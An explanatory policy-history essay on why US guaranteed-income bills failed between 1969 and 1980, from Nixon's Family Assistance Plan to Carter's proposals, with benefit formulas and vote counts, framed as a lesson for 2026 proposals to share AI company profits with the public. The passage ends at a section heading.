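# What the defeat of guaranteed-income bills in the 1970s teaches about promises to share AI profits

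## What were the guaranteed-income bills, and what is being promised from AI?

A guaranteed income is a minimum income that the government pays to people whose own income falls below a set level. The United States came close to adopting one in 1970, when the House of Representatives passed President Richard Nixon's Family Assistance Plan, which would have guaranteed a minimum federal income to poor families with children. The vote was 243 to 155 (Guerra-Pujol 2020, *Guaranteed Income*), but the bill died in the Senate that December. Congress enacted none of the versions that followed over the next decade.

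In 2026, with the largest artificial intelligence companies heading for valuations in the trillions of dollars, politicians and company leaders have proposed ways of sharing the gains with the public. President Trump says he wants the public to get a cut of the boom, Hembree (2026) reported in June in *Who Gets the AI Money?* That month Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill to give the public half of the largest AI companies, according to his Senate office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill would do this through a one-time 50 percent tax on the companies' stock, Newsday (2026) reported. OpenAI and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, have published their own ideas, as the blogger Cameron (2026) notes in *Silicon Valley Socialism*. The companies may be acting out of self-interest. Zuckerman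 (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that they may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble turning a profit.

Most of these ideas use one of three mechanisms. Under a windfall clause, a company binds itself in advance to give away a share of any profits above a very high threshold. A public wealth fund (or sovereign wealth fund) is an investment fund owned by the government. In this case it would hold shares in AI companies, and its returns would go to citizens or public services. A tax on AI could fall on the chips and computing power that train and run the systems (a compute tax) or on the sale and use of what they produce (a token tax).

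All of this concerns where the money would come from. Nixon's plan drew on ordinary federal revenue and specified where the money would go, down to the dollar. Congress fought over those amounts, so the comparison has to start with how the payment worked.

### The negative income tax

Nixon's plan was a negative income tax, although he avoided the phrase and, as Guerra-Pujol notes, told a television audience that his floor was not a guaranteed income at all. A negative income tax is a guaranteed income run like a tax. A family with no earnings gets the full payment, and the payment shrinks by a fixed share of each dollar the family earns. Moffitt (2003), in *The Negative Income Tax and the Evolution of U.S. Welfare Policy*, writes it as B = G − tY. B is the payment, G is the guarantee level (what a family receives when it earns nothing), t is the benefit-reduction rate (the share of each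 extra dollar that the government takes back through a smaller payment) and Y is earnings. If the government ignores the first part of a family's earnings, Y covers only the rest. In words:

payment = guarantee − rate × counted earnings

break-even income = guarantee ÷ rate + ignored earnings

The break-even income is the level of earnings at which the payment reaches zero.

Nixon (1969), in *Special Message to the Congress on Reform of the Nation's Welfare System*, proposed guaranteeing a family of four $1,600 a year. The payment would fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $60 a month, or $720 a year. The first $720 was exempt to allow for the cost of clothes, fares and payroll taxes that came with working. The payment therefore reached zero at earnings of $1,600 ÷ 0.5 + $720 = $3,920 a year. *The Family Assistance Plan* (Bawden, Cain and Hausman, 1970) gives the same figure.

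| Earnings in the year | Counted earnings | Payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| $500 | $0 | $1,600 | $2,100 |
| $1,000 | $280 | $1,460 | $2,460 |
| $2,000 | $1,280 | $960 | $2,960 |
| $3,000 | $2,280 | $460 | $3,460 |
| $3,920 | $3,200 | $0 | $3,920 |

Total income rises on every line, so a family always gains by earning more. But the guarantee was less than half the poverty line of $3,720 for a family of four. A family with no aid besides this payment had to earn $3,520 to get out of poverty.

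Raising the $1,600 guarantee to the poverty line without changing the rest of the formula would raise the break-even income to $8,160, so the government would be sending money to families with more than twice a poverty income. Raising the rate at which benefits fall as earnings rise would bring the break-even income back down, but it would also shrink the reward for working. Keeping the guarantee at $1,600 and cutting that rate to one third would encourage work, but the break-even income would still rise to $5,520. No plan can combine an adequate guarantee, a strong reward for work and a modest budget, and a legislator who cares most about any one of them has a reason to vote against a plan that favors the other two.

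The plan covered only families with children. The 50 percent rate applied to wages and self-employment income. Income from pensions, rents, dividends or unemployment insurance reduced the payment dollar for dollar, which Bawden and colleagues thought would discourage people from claiming benefits they had a right to. Adults who could work had to register and accept a suitable job or training, except mothers of preschool children. A father who refused would lose his own part of the payment, but the rest of the family would keep theirs.

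A universal basic income, the policy people now mention most often alongside AI, is a regular payment to everyone, whatever they earn. Levine, Watts and colleagues, in *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments*, treat it as related to a negative income tax because both guarantee a minimum, though a negative income tax gives money only to people with low incomes. A poor family can end up with the same amount under either policy. If the government paid every family of four $1,600 and taxed all earnings above $720 at 50 percent, a family that earned $2,000 would receive $1,600, pay $640 and end up with $2,960, as in the table. The policies differ above the break-even income, where a basic income still goes to millions of comfortable families, so the government has to raise far more money. In his message, Nixon rejected a guaranteed minimum "for everyone," saying it would destroy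 the motive to work and make the industrious pay for "the leisure of the lazy."

### Welfare as it stood in 1969

Nixon wanted to replace Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main form of cash welfare. The federal government paid part of the cost, and each state set its own rules and amounts. A family of four received $171 a month on average, but state averages ranged from $39 ($468 a year) to $263. Costs had more than tripled since 1960, to an estimated $3.3 billion. In his televised *Address to the Nation on Domestic Programs* (1969), three days before his message to Congress, Nixon called the whole system "a colossal failure."

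AFDC existed mainly for families without a father at home. More than half the states gave nothing to a family whose father was unemployed, and no state helped one whose father worked full time, however little he earned. Bawden and colleagues report that almost half of the country's poor lived in families headed by an able-bodied man under 65, and that nearly 60 percent of those had a breadwinner who worked full time, year-round.

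In the states that did help unemployed fathers, this rule created what economists call a notch, a point where earning slightly more makes a family poorer because it loses a whole benefit at once. An unemployed father who took a full-time job at a low wage could lose the entire payment.

For mothers already on welfare, Nixon's plan differed less from the existing rules than some accounts suggest. Zelleke (2019) writes in *Fifty Years Later, Reflecting on the Defeat of Nixon's Family Assistance Plan* that a family lost AFDC as soon as the recipient took even a low-paying job. The traditional rule came close to that, since it cut the payment by a dollar for each dollar earned, but Congress had already softened it. According to Peel's Library of Congress report, *The Negative Income Tax and Other Welfare Proposals* (1967), from July 1969 states had to ignore the first $30 of monthly earnings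 and a third of the rest. Under that rule, a mother who earned $2,000 in a year lost about $1,093 of her welfare payment, before any allowance for work expenses. Under Nixon's formula, she would have lost $640. The radical part of the plan was the $960 it offered to a family whose father earned the same $2,000, because AFDC gave that family nothing.

States with high payments would have gained little from the new floor. Nixon counted 30 states whose payments already exceeded it, while Bawden and colleagues counted 42, apparently because he used average payments and they used the amount a state guaranteed to a family with no income. By either count, the states with the lowest payments, most of them in the South, would have seen the largest change.

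### Friedman and the economists

The economist Milton Friedman made the negative income tax famous in his 1962 book *Capitalism and Freedom*. Zamora Vargas's *Welfare without the Welfare State* notes that he had worked out the idea in the early 1940s. His version, as Peel describes it, used the existing tax return. In the late 1960s a family of four could earn $3,000 before owing income tax. Friedman proposed that a family below that line should receive half of the gap: $1,500 if it earned nothing, or $500 if it earned $2,000.

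Friedman wanted this payment to replace almost everything else. The programs he wanted to abolish included public housing, urban renewal, farm price supports, unemployment insurance and old-age insurance. He thought that many of these did little for the poor, and that cash would help poor people with less government. He also had a technical reason, which was that a family drawing on several programs at once can lose benefits from each of them as it earns more. The version of Nixon's bill that reached Congress kept food stamps, and under its formula a family that earned an extra dollar would lose 50 cents of its cash payment and then about 15 cents of food stamps. Friedman raised this objection before Congress in 1969, Moffitt writes, and in May 1970 he dropped his support for the bill.

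In May 1968 more than 1,200 economists signed a letter asking Congress for a national system of income guarantees and supplements. James Tobin, Paul Samuelson and John Kenneth Galbraith were among the sponsors. Friedman did not sign. Guerra-Pujol thinks this was most likely because the letter implied adding a guarantee to existing programs, while Friedman would accept one only as a replacement for them.

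That reading is an inference from the word "supplements," which can also mean a top-up to low wages, as it did when Nixon used it a year later. Tobin's plan also makes the contrast less clear. He proposed $400 a year per person and a tax rate of one third, which gave a family of five $2,000 and a break-even income of $6,000. He put the gross cost at $14 billion a year and expected to recover much of the roughly $5 billion that governments then spent on public assistance, because he wanted his payment to replace that assistance eventually. But he kept Social Security and unemployment insurance, which Friedman wanted to abolish as well. So supporters of a negative income tax agreed on a formula but disagreed about how much of the welfare state to keep.

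Another group of advocates made arguments much closer to those of 2026. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Johnson a memorandum that called for a guaranteed income to meet the impact of new technology. The writer Robert Theobald started from Thomas Jefferson's view that a man is free only if he can support himself from his own land. He argued that there was no longer enough land to go round, so freedom now required a right to what the machines produce. His argument is close to the case for a public stake in AI. Nixon used none of this reasoning in his message, and argued instead from welfare costs, broken families and low wages.

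### What the 1970s can show

The record of the 1970s bears on three questions about the AI proposals, one of which is whether a coalition will hold together. Republicans and Democrats voted for Nixon's plan in the House for different reasons. A similar mix of supporters is forming now, as Trump and Sanders both talk about public ownership of AI but presumably mean different things by it.

Another question is whether lawmakers read the evidence correctly. Between 1968 and 1980 the federal government ran four experiments in which it paid families a negative income tax and measured how much they worked. Few social policies have been tested better before a vote. Any plan to share AI gains will rest on weaker evidence, such as forecasts of profits and job losses, which Congress will also have to interpret.

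The last question is whether people will believe a promise about future money. Nixon asked for an extra $4 billion in the first year and predicted that the country would eventually save more than that as fewer people came to depend on welfare. AI companies that promise a share of future profits would pay later, and the promise costs them almost nothing today. It also has a commitment problem, because the company will have both a reason and the power to break the promise when the time comes to keep it. The 1970s offer only indirect help on this question, because Congress was judging a forecast about poor families, not the good faith of a rich company.

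Guerra-Pujol concludes from this one episode that any universal basic income will most likely fail unless supporters can pay people a meaningful income without weakening the incentive to work or breaking the budget. But his own account gives reason to doubt that this problem killed the bill. The House passed it without solving that problem. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the Nixon adviser who championed the plan, believed that at least sixty senators would have voted for it if it had reached the floor. Moynihan was not a neutral judge, but if he was roughly right, one committee and a crowded calendar stopped the bill.

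A single case can disprove a general claim. The 1970 bill showed that a guaranteed income could win a majority in the House and that a president's backing was not enough to get one enacted. A case can also reveal a way of failing that planners had not considered. But it cannot show how often that failure occurs, and it cannot separate causes that were present together, as the cost, the committee chairman's hostility and the president's second thoughts were in 1970. The second House vote, in 1971, adds less evidence than a separate case would, because the president and the chairman were the same. Finding out which of those causes mattered requires looking at promises that survived some of the same obstacles.

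## What happened to the guaranteed-income bills between 1969 and 1980?

Congress took up a guaranteed income for families, or something close to one, four times between 1969 and 1980. The House passed three of the four bills, but the Senate never approved the family payment. Two other plans, one from a presidential commission and one from the 1972 Democratic candidate George McGovern, never came to a vote.

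| Proposal | Guarantee for a family of four | Earnings at which a family stopped gaining | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heineman commission, 1969 | $2,400 | $4,800 | Report to the president |
| Family Assistance Plan (H.R. 16311), 1970 | $1,600, plus food stamps | $3,920 | Senate Finance Committee, after House passage |
| H.R. 1, 1971–72 | $2,400, no food stamps | $4,320 | Senate floor and conference, after House passage |
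| McGovern's grant, 1972 | $4,000 | About $12,000 | Withdrawn during the campaign |
| Carter's Program for Better Jobs and Income, 1977 | $4,200, or $2,300 with an adult able to work; no food stamps | $8,400 | House, before a floor vote |
| Carter's reduced bill, 1979 | Cash and food stamps worth 65 percent of the poverty line | Varied by state | Senate, after House passage |

These amounts are in the dollars of the time. Prices rose by about 65 percent between 1969 and 1977, so the smaller of President Carter's two amounts was worth less than Nixon's $1,600.

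### The first bill in the House

Nixon announced his plan on television on August 8, 1969, alongside a proposal to share federal tax revenue with the states, and sent Congress the details three days later. Besides payments to families, he proposed a minimum benefit of $65 a month for aged, blind and disabled people. States were then paying these groups separate benefits that ranged from $40 a month for an aged person in one state to $145 for a blind person in another. Congress considered both proposals for three years, but only the idea of a minimum for these three groups became law.

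In January 1968 President Johnson, a Democrat, appointed a twelve-member commission under Ben Heineman, a railroad executive, to study whether a negative income tax was feasible. Its report, released on November 12, 1969, recommended $2,400 for a family of four, with some support continuing up to earnings of $4,800, according to Remapping Debate's *Guaranteed income's moment in the sun*. Those figures imply that benefits would have fallen by 50 cents for every dollar earned, starting with the first. A family that earned $2,000 would have received $1,400, compared with $960 under Nixon's plan. The commission also wanted to pay anyone in need, while Nixon's plan left out single adults and childless couples unless they were aged, blind or disabled. Even so, Guerra-Pujol notes, the commission supported the Republican president's plan in principle.

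The administration's bill went on October 3 to the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law. Its chairman, Wilbur Mills, a Democrat from Arkansas, held eighteen days of public hearings. On the last day, November 13, he voiced strong reservations about the plan. The committee then worked on the bill in private until late February.

Mills made two large changes. Nixon's message had said that cash would gradually replace food stamps for these families, but Mills's version let them have both. Nixon's draft also required the 42 states that already paid more than the new federal floor to make up the difference for families on their rolls. Mills added a federal refund of 30 percent of what the states spent on this.

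*Material Related to H.R. 16311* (1970), a set of charts prepared by the Senate Finance Committee's staff, lists the bill's terms. The federal government would pay $500 a year for each of the first two people in a family and $300 for each additional person, or $1,600 for a family of four and $2,500 for a family of seven. States would have to top this up to what they were paying in January 1970, or to the poverty line if that was lower. They would not have to top up payments to families whose father worked full time, and the federal government would not reimburse them if they did.

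The committee approved the bill on February 26, 1970, by 21 votes to 3. The three dissenters, all Democrats, wrote that the cash-incentive approach was neither proven nor sound. One of them, Al Ullman of Oregon, chaired the committee when Carter sent Congress his plan seven years later.

Mills then asked the House for a closed rule, which would bar floor amendments and leave members to choose between his bill and the existing welfare system. David Dennis, a Republican opposed to the rule, complained that it treated members "as the idiot children of the whole political process." Another opponent, H. Allen Smith, said an open rule would have let members try to raise the $1,600, and predicted that the figure would start growing as soon as the bill passed. The House adopted the rule on April 15 by only 205 votes to 183, and passed the bill the next day by 243 to 155 (Voteview, *Key Vote 91st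 Congress > House > Vote 222*).

### Seven months in the Senate Finance Committee

Russell Long, a Louisiana Democrat, chaired the Senate Finance Committee and opened its hearings on April 29, 1970. Six days earlier, he had attacked the bill on the Senate floor, saying that a father who worked full time for low pay could raise his family's income by quitting. The staff's charts show that he was right about some states. Their example is a state that guaranteed $3,000 to a family of four and already helped families whose father was unemployed, which federal rules defined as working less than 30 hours a week.

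| Father's work | Earnings | Federal payment | State supplement | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,600 | $1,400 | $3,000 |
| Part time | $2,000 | $960 | $1,187 | $4,147 |
| Full time | $2,000 | $960 | $0 | $2,960 |

A father who earned $2,000 at a full-time job left his family $40 worse off than if he had not worked, and $1,187 worse off than if he had earned the same money in fewer hours. The loss occurred because the state supplement stopped when his job became full time. Under the federal payment alone, a family was always better off earning more. In a state that paid nothing to families of unemployed fathers, the bill itself would have created this loss, because it required every state to start paying them a supplement.

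Senators found similar losses elsewhere. On the second day John Williams of Delaware, the senior Republican, went through the benefits a family could lose all at once as its earnings rose, including Medicaid and public housing. Long asked, "Why don't we junk the whole thing and start all over again?" On the third day, May 1, he suspended the hearings and told Robert Finch, the secretary of health, education and welfare, to come back with a revised bill.

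Nixon (1970) announced the revision in June in *Statement Announcing Extensions of Welfare Reform Proposals*, which promised changes well beyond the family payment. Food stamp prices and public housing rents would rise evenly with income, and a new health insurance program would replace Medicaid for poor families. Almost none of this was in the bill. According to the staff account in the Senate Finance Committee's *H.R. 16311, The Family Assistance Act of 1970* (1970), the administration meant to change food stamps by its own authority, housing through a separate bill, and Medicaid through legislation that it would not submit until the following February.

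The administration dealt with the notch for fathers inside the bill by cutting benefits. The federal government would no longer help pay for state supplements to families of unemployed fathers, so that they would fare no better than families of fathers with jobs. About 450,000 people on welfare faced a substantial cut. Another change to the state supplements would have reduced or ended payments to more than a million others. Even with these cuts, the new version would have cost $1.1 billion a year more than the House committee had estimated for its own bill. Of that increase, $500 million came from welfare costs that were already rising faster than assumed, $400 million from more families collecting food stamps, and $200 million from social services.

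Hearings resumed on July 21, with Elliot Richardson in Finch's place. Long called the new plan "a worse bill—and a more costly bill" than the one the House had passed. He kept calling witnesses until September 10. They included mayors, governors, union officials and an official who described the negative income tax experiment the government was already running in New Jersey.

Abraham Ribicoff, a Connecticut Democrat who thought $1,600 too low but wanted a law, proposed a compromise in which the government would test the plan in the field for twelve months before it took effect everywhere. Nixon agreed on August 28 to a one-year test in three areas. The third version, which Richardson's deputy John Veneman brought to the committee on October 13, cut the test to at most two areas. Payments to families headed by mothers would begin on January 1, 1972, two months before the report on the test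 was due. Those families, together with the families of disabled fathers and some unemployed fathers, made up more than half the expected caseload.

The committee's staff estimated that the department would have at most eight months of experience to report on. Congress would first have to appropriate money, which in recent years it had not done before April, and the department would then have to negotiate contracts and finish collecting results early enough to write them up. Congress would have four months to act on the report before the remaining families joined. The staff doubted that the administration "seriously contemplates" any change as a result. They also found that the food stamp change promised in June had not happened, that the Senate had rejected the promised housing change, and that many families would still lose money by earning more.

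This was a staff document, printed on November 5 under a chairman who opposed the bill, and nobody on the committee had reviewed it. But its arithmetic is correct, and Congress could not use a test to decide whether to send payments if the results came after the first checks went out.

The committee rejected the plan by 10 votes to 6 on November 20, 1970, with one of its seventeen members not voting. Fred Harris of Oklahoma, who supported a guaranteed income, voted no because the bill did too little. Guerra-Pujol writes that Long voted last, and voted yes once he could see that the bill had lost.

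Long reported the result to the Senate the following month. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Social Security Amendments of 1970* (1970), he explained that the committee had settled the question in advance because it expected senators to try to attach family assistance to the Social Security bill on the floor. The committee's version of the bill included tests of several alternatives to the existing welfare system. The committee's report, also titled *Social Security Amendments of 1970* (1970), described them as trials of "welfare and workfare plans" to be held before any new departure in welfare law. The committee had thus adopted Ribicoff's idea of testing first but dropped the commitment to go ahead afterward.

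Ribicoff and Wallace Bennett, a Utah Republican, still planned to offer the family payment on the Senate floor, as an amendment to the Social Security bill on December 17. By then the bill also carried import quotas on textiles and shoes, and senators had added foreign aid to the agenda. Opponents of the aid began a filibuster, others threatened one over the quotas, and the Senate never voted on the family payment. On December 29 it removed all three and passed the rest. The House and Senate did not settle their differences before the session ended, so the Social Security increase failed too, for the time being.

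### H.R. 1, 1971 and 1972

Mills made welfare the top priority of the new Congress, so the next bill was numbered H.R. 1. The 687-page bill combined a 5 percent increase in Social Security benefits, a federal takeover of aid to aged, blind and disabled people, and the family payment (Title IV).

H.R. 1 raised the guarantee for a family of four to $2,400, but the increase was smaller than it looked because families that received the payment lost their food stamps, which had been worth more than $800 a year to a family with no earnings. Families still kept their first $720 of earnings but then lost 67 cents of each further dollar instead of 50, so the payment ended at $2,400 ÷ ⅔ + $720 = $4,320. States no longer had to supplement the payment.

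In June 1971 William Colmer, the Mississippi Democrat who chaired the House Rules Committee, agreed to another closed rule on the condition that Mills allow a single motion to strike Title IV from the bill, Time magazine reported. Colmer saw the payment as a step toward socialism. Ron Dellums, a first-term Democrat from Berkeley, called the $2,400 payment "feeble and ludicrous" because it was far below the poverty line. Mills told members that no other welfare bill would come up during that session. The motion to strike failed by 234 to 187, and the House passed the bill on June 22 by 288 to 132.

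The bill received 288 votes, 45 more than the 1970 bill had fourteen months earlier, but some of those members accepted Title IV to get the Social Security increase. The vote to keep Title IV is a better measure of support for a guaranteed income. It drew 234 supporters, 56 percent of those voting, compared with 61 percent for the 1970 bill.

Nixon's position was becoming less clear. He publicly urged the House to pass the bill, but the Nixon Library's *Welfare Reform* (2023), a guide to the White House tapes, lists "Possible veto of Welfare Reform" as a topic of his conversation with his adviser John Ehrlichman on June 9, less than two weeks before the vote. On August 15, in the speech that announced wage and price controls, he asked Congress to delay the start of the new system by a year.

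Long's committee worked on H.R. 1 until the autumn of 1972. The Senate Finance Committee's *Social Security Amendments of 1972* (1972) lists twenty days of public hearings, which filled seven volumes, and sixty-nine closed sessions on the bill. For families with a parent able to work, the committee replaced the bill's payment with the offer of a government job paying about $2,400 a year. A family whose parent turned down the job would get nothing.

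Ribicoff still wanted the payment and proposed a version with a $2,600 guarantee. Officials in Nixon's welfare department were willing to bargain with him, but in late June 1972 Nixon announced that he would stay with H.R. 1 as the House had passed it. The Senate then had three plans before it: Long's jobs plan, Ribicoff's $2,600 guarantee and Nixon's $2,400 guarantee. In early October the Senate set Ribicoff's aside by 52 votes to 34. It then voted narrowly to test all three plans in a few places instead of enacting any of them, and passed the rest of the bill by 68 to 5.

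A House-Senate conference committee reconciled the two versions of H.R. 1. It dropped both the House's national family payment and the Senate's tests, but kept the Social Security and Medicare provisions and the federal takeover of aid to aged, blind and disabled people. On October 17 the House approved the result by 305 to 1 and the Senate by 61 to 0. Nixon, who had called the family payment the center of his domestic program, signed the bill without it on October 30, a week before he won a second term.

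### McGovern's $1,000

His opponent in that election, Senator George McGovern of South Dakota, had made the largest offer of the decade. In January 1972 McGovern proposed paying $1,000 a year to every person in the country. James Tobin, whose own negative income tax had been more modest, helped design the plan. A family of four would receive $4,000, close to the poverty line that year. Everyone would get the money, and taxes would take it back from the better off. A family of four would break even at an income of about $12,000, which implies a tax rate of one third.

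McGovern's proposed grant of $1,000 per person was the only universal basic income that a major-party nominee put forward in this period, and it never became a bill. Hubert Humphrey, his rival for the Democratic nomination, attacked it in televised debates before the California primary in June, where McGovern had trouble stating its cost. The White House was also following the proposal; the Nixon Library lists a conversation on August 17 about a coming speech on welfare reform and the "$1000 per person" proposal. At the end of August, McGovern replaced the universal grant with a guarantee of about $4,000 in cash and food stamps for families of four who could not support themselves through work, together with public jobs for people who could. He lost the November election, carrying one state.

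### Carter's two attempts

Proposals for a guaranteed income continued briefly into the Ford administration, the economist David Henderson notes in a review of a history of the subject. Officials in the welfare department drafted another negative income tax in 1974, but Ford did not send it to Congress.

On August 6, 1977, Jimmy Carter proposed the Program for Better Jobs and Income, which would have replaced AFDC, food stamps and the new federal program for aged, blind and disabled people with a single cash payment. He also promised up to 1.4 million public jobs. The payment had two scales. A family of four in which nobody could reasonably be asked to work, such as a mother with small children, would get $4,200 and lose 50 cents for each dollar of other income. A family of four with an adult able to work would get $2,300, lose nothing for its first $3,800 in earnings, and lose 50 cents for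 each dollar after that. If that family earned $5,000, it would receive $1,700.

Both scales reached zero at the same earnings:

higher scale: $4,200 ÷ 0.5 = $8,400

lower scale: $2,300 ÷ 0.5 + $3,800 = $8,400

Carter's designers had therefore split Nixon's single formula in two. Families least able to earn would get a higher guarantee. Those who could work would get a lower one, but could earn a substantial amount before their benefits were reduced. If the adult searched for a period and found no job, the family would move to the higher guarantee.

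House leaders gave the bill to a special subcommittee under James Corman, a California Democrat, which approved a version close to Carter's in February 1978, but the bill still had to get through the full committees. Ullman, who had voted against Nixon's plan in 1970, now chaired Ways and Means and favored a much smaller plan. Talks on a compromise failed, and in June the leaders gave up for the year. In the Senate, Long still chaired the Finance Committee, and Moynihan, by then a senator from New York, led its subcommittee on welfare. Neither chamber voted on the bill.

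Carter came back in May 1979 with a proposal that left the existing programs in place. Every state would have to bring a family's cash and food stamps up to at least 65 percent of the poverty line and help two-parent families in which the main earner was out of work. A separate bill would pay for jobs and training. The proposal set a national minimum for people in the welfare system or just outside it, but it offered no new payment to the kind of family that had mattered most in 1969, one with a father who worked full time all year for low wages. The House passed the cash bill on November 7, 1979, by 222 to 184. The Senate never voted on it, and it expired at the end of 1980, after Carter had lost reelection.

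### What did pass

The part of H.R. 1 that survived the conference created Supplemental Security Income (SSI). From January 1974 the federal government would replace the states' separate programs with one national payment to poor people who were aged, blind or disabled. The law guaranteed $130 a month for one person, twice the $65 that Nixon had proposed in 1969, and $195 for a couple.

SSI is a negative income tax. The first $20 a month of almost any income does not count, nor does the next $65 of earnings. After that, the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned and by a full dollar for each dollar from a pension or other source. At the rates in the 1972 law, a single person with no other income would get $1,560 a year, almost as much as Nixon had offered a mother with three children. A couple would get $2,340, close to the $2,400 that H.R. 1 would have given a family of four. Congress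 raised the monthly amounts to $140 and $210 before the first payments went out. Time had listed the federal takeover of this aid among the proposals on which most members of the House agreed, even while they fought over Title IV.

In 1975, working families got a tax credit instead of a guaranteed income. Long had put what he called a work bonus into his committee's version of H.R. 1, and he kept returning to the idea after 1972. Congress adopted it as the Earned Income Tax Credit, in a tax cut meant to fight a recession, and Ford signed it on March 29, 1975. A family with children received 10 percent of its earnings up to $4,000, for a maximum of $400. Above $4,000, the credit shrank by 10 cents for each further dollar and ended at $8,000. If the credit exceeded the family's income tax, the Treasury paid the family the difference.

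| Earnings in the year | Nixon's payment, 1970 bill | Tax credit, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,600 | $0 |
| $2,000 | $960 | $200 |
| $4,000 | $0 | $400 |
| $6,000 | $0 | $200 |
| $8,000 | $0 | $0 |

The credit went to many of the same working fathers whom Nixon had wanted to reach. Unlike his plan, it paid nothing to families with no earnings, and the payment rose with the first dollars a family earned. Congress enacted it for a single year, renewed it, and made it permanent in 1978, the same year that House leaders gave up on Carter's first plan.

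## Why did the bills fail?

Writers on the defeat agree about most of the events but disagree about which ones mattered. Moynihan, who worked in the White House, put much of the blame on liberals who would not help Nixon in *The Politics of a Guaranteed Income* (1973). Guerra-Pujol blames Long. Others blame Southern employers, faults in the bill, American attitudes toward the poor, or Nixon himself. More than one of these explanations can be right, but each implies something about who would have voted no and when, and some fit the actual votes badly.

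### Pressure from both sides

Moynihan thought a senator who received the House bill could cooperate with the president, deny him a victory, realign by joining a new majority that cut across the parties, or outbid him by demanding something bigger. In Guerra-Pujol's retelling, Ribicoff is the example of cooperation and Harris is the example of outbidding. Most of the Finance Committee opposed the bill.

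Harris told the committee in April 1970 that his own substitute would replace the existing system with a uniform national one, phased in over several years, according to the hearing transcript, the Senate Finance Committee's *Family Assistance Act of 1970* (1970). He kept pressing for more, and in November he voted against the $1,600.

Outside Congress, the National Welfare Rights Organization, a group of welfare recipients, asked for $5,500 a year for a family of four, more than three times Nixon's figure and almost 50 percent above the poverty line. Under Nixon's formula, a $5,500 guarantee would have provided payments to families earning up to $11,720, when the typical American family had an income of about $9,900. Some liberal members of the House backed that guarantee, but Heffernan (1974), in *The Failure of Welfare Reform*, reports that they admitted to the political scientists Bill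 Cavala and Aaron Wildavsky that their support was "nominal" and not very serious.

The organization had stronger grounds for opposing the bill than its demand for $5,500. Many welfare recipients in Northern cities would have gained nothing from the plan, and some would have lost income. The Senate Finance Committee's staff calculated that a New York City mother of three working full time at the minimum wage would have $5,547 a year in earnings and welfare under the House bill, down from $6,027 under existing law. Her total fell because the bill dropped a separate allowance for work expenses. The June revision then cut payments to the families of unemployed fathers. Officials could also require recipients to take jobs at $1.20 an hour when the minimum wage was $1.60.

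Moynihan conceded that the plan would at first help the working poor relative to people on welfare, and wrote that the administration had chosen this on purpose. The journalist Tom Wicker reviewed Moynihan's book in The New York Review of Books in 1973. He supported a guaranteed income but asked why anyone had expected welfare mothers to take the long view. He thought that no interest group does so and that nobody was asking conservatives to.

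The committee rejected the plan by 10 to 6, so supporters needed three of the ten opponents to change sides, or four if Long had followed his own views and voted no. The liberals' discontent therefore decided the outcome only if at least two other members joined Harris in voting no for that reason.

By 1972 a bill was even harder to pass. Heffernan describes three camps in the Senate: conservatives behind Long, liberals behind Ribicoff, and a Nixon group without a leader. Any bill needed the support of two camps, and no two had a strong reason to work together. McGovern's nomination removed the last chance. Nixon would not compromise on an issue where his opponent was so weak, and the Senate's liberals could not be seen abandoning their own candidate.

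Moynihan also argued that liberals disliked Nixon too much to give him a victory. This may well have been true of some of them, but it cannot have been the main obstacle to a guaranteed income. Carter was a Democrat with a Democratic Congress, and his 1977 plan never reached a vote in the House.

### The South

Vincent and Vee Burke, in *Nixon's Good Deed* (1974), counted the April 1970 House vote by region. Their figures for the eleven states of the old Confederacy, which Guerra-Pujol reproduces, leave the following for the rest of the country:

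| House members | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Democrats | 11 | 60 |
| Southern Republicans | 6 | 19 |
| Everyone else | 226 | 76 |

Half the votes against the bill came from the South. Outside the South, three in four members voted for it. Region mattered more than party, since Southerners of both parties heavily opposed the plan.

This seems odd at first, because the South had the most poor people and the lowest welfare payments. Long complained that 35 percent of Mississippi's population would end up on the rolls. That would have brought a great deal of federal money to Mississippi, but it would have gone to poor families, not to the state's treasury. Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia pointed out at the hearings that six large states, led by California and New York, would get most of the bill's savings for state governments.

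Zelleke argues that Southern elites opposed the bills because they depended on a steady supply of people with no alternative to low-paid work on farms and in textile mills, laundries and private homes. A guarantee of $1,600 equaled the pay for 1,333 hours of work at $1.20 an hour, about two-thirds of a full working year. A family with that much could afford to turn down a bad job. Long seems to have understood this. According to a New York Times article that Zelleke cites, he told Richardson, "I can't get anybody to iron my shirts!"

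The sociologist Jill Quadagno argues, according to *La oportunidad perdida* (Cánovas Soler, 2026), that Southern senators felt threatened by federal control of a program that had long been used to control poor people. Race is part of both accounts. Long had called welfare mothers "brood mares," and the local officials who decided who got welfare in the South were mostly white. Zelleke argues against a purely racial explanation on the ground that the plan's designers were aiming at low-paid white workers and that most of the South's poor were white.

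The federal aid that Southern members accepted helps to narrow down their objection. In October 1972 the House voted 305 to 1 for a federal takeover of aid to the aged, blind and disabled, so federal control cannot have been the whole objection. Heffernan noticed that the traditional defenders of states' rights showed little interest in a state's right to run its own welfare system. Long also created the tax credit for low-paid workers, which went to Black and white families alike. He and his colleagues accepted federal money for poor Southerners who were too old or sick to work, or who were already working. They objected to cash for people who might otherwise have had to take a job, as the labor-market account predicts.

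Southern members alone could not defeat the bill, though, and the House passed it over their opposition. Five of the Finance Committee's seventeen members came from the old Confederacy, and one of them, Long, voted yes for show, so at least six of the ten votes against came from other regions. The South had only 22 senators in 1972, when the Senate set Ribicoff's version aside by 52 to 34, so at least 30 of those 52 votes came from elsewhere.

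The South's real advantage was that its Democrats held the committee chairs. Long used his to delay the bill for seven months, and Zelleke reports that Long, at the end of his career, called its defeat the most rewarding victory of his four decades in the Senate. But Mills of Arkansas used his chair to push the same bill through the House. Wicker argues that the plan advanced only while one man's decision was enough, first Nixon's and then Mills's, and failed as soon as it needed a consensus.

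### Raises that cost a family money

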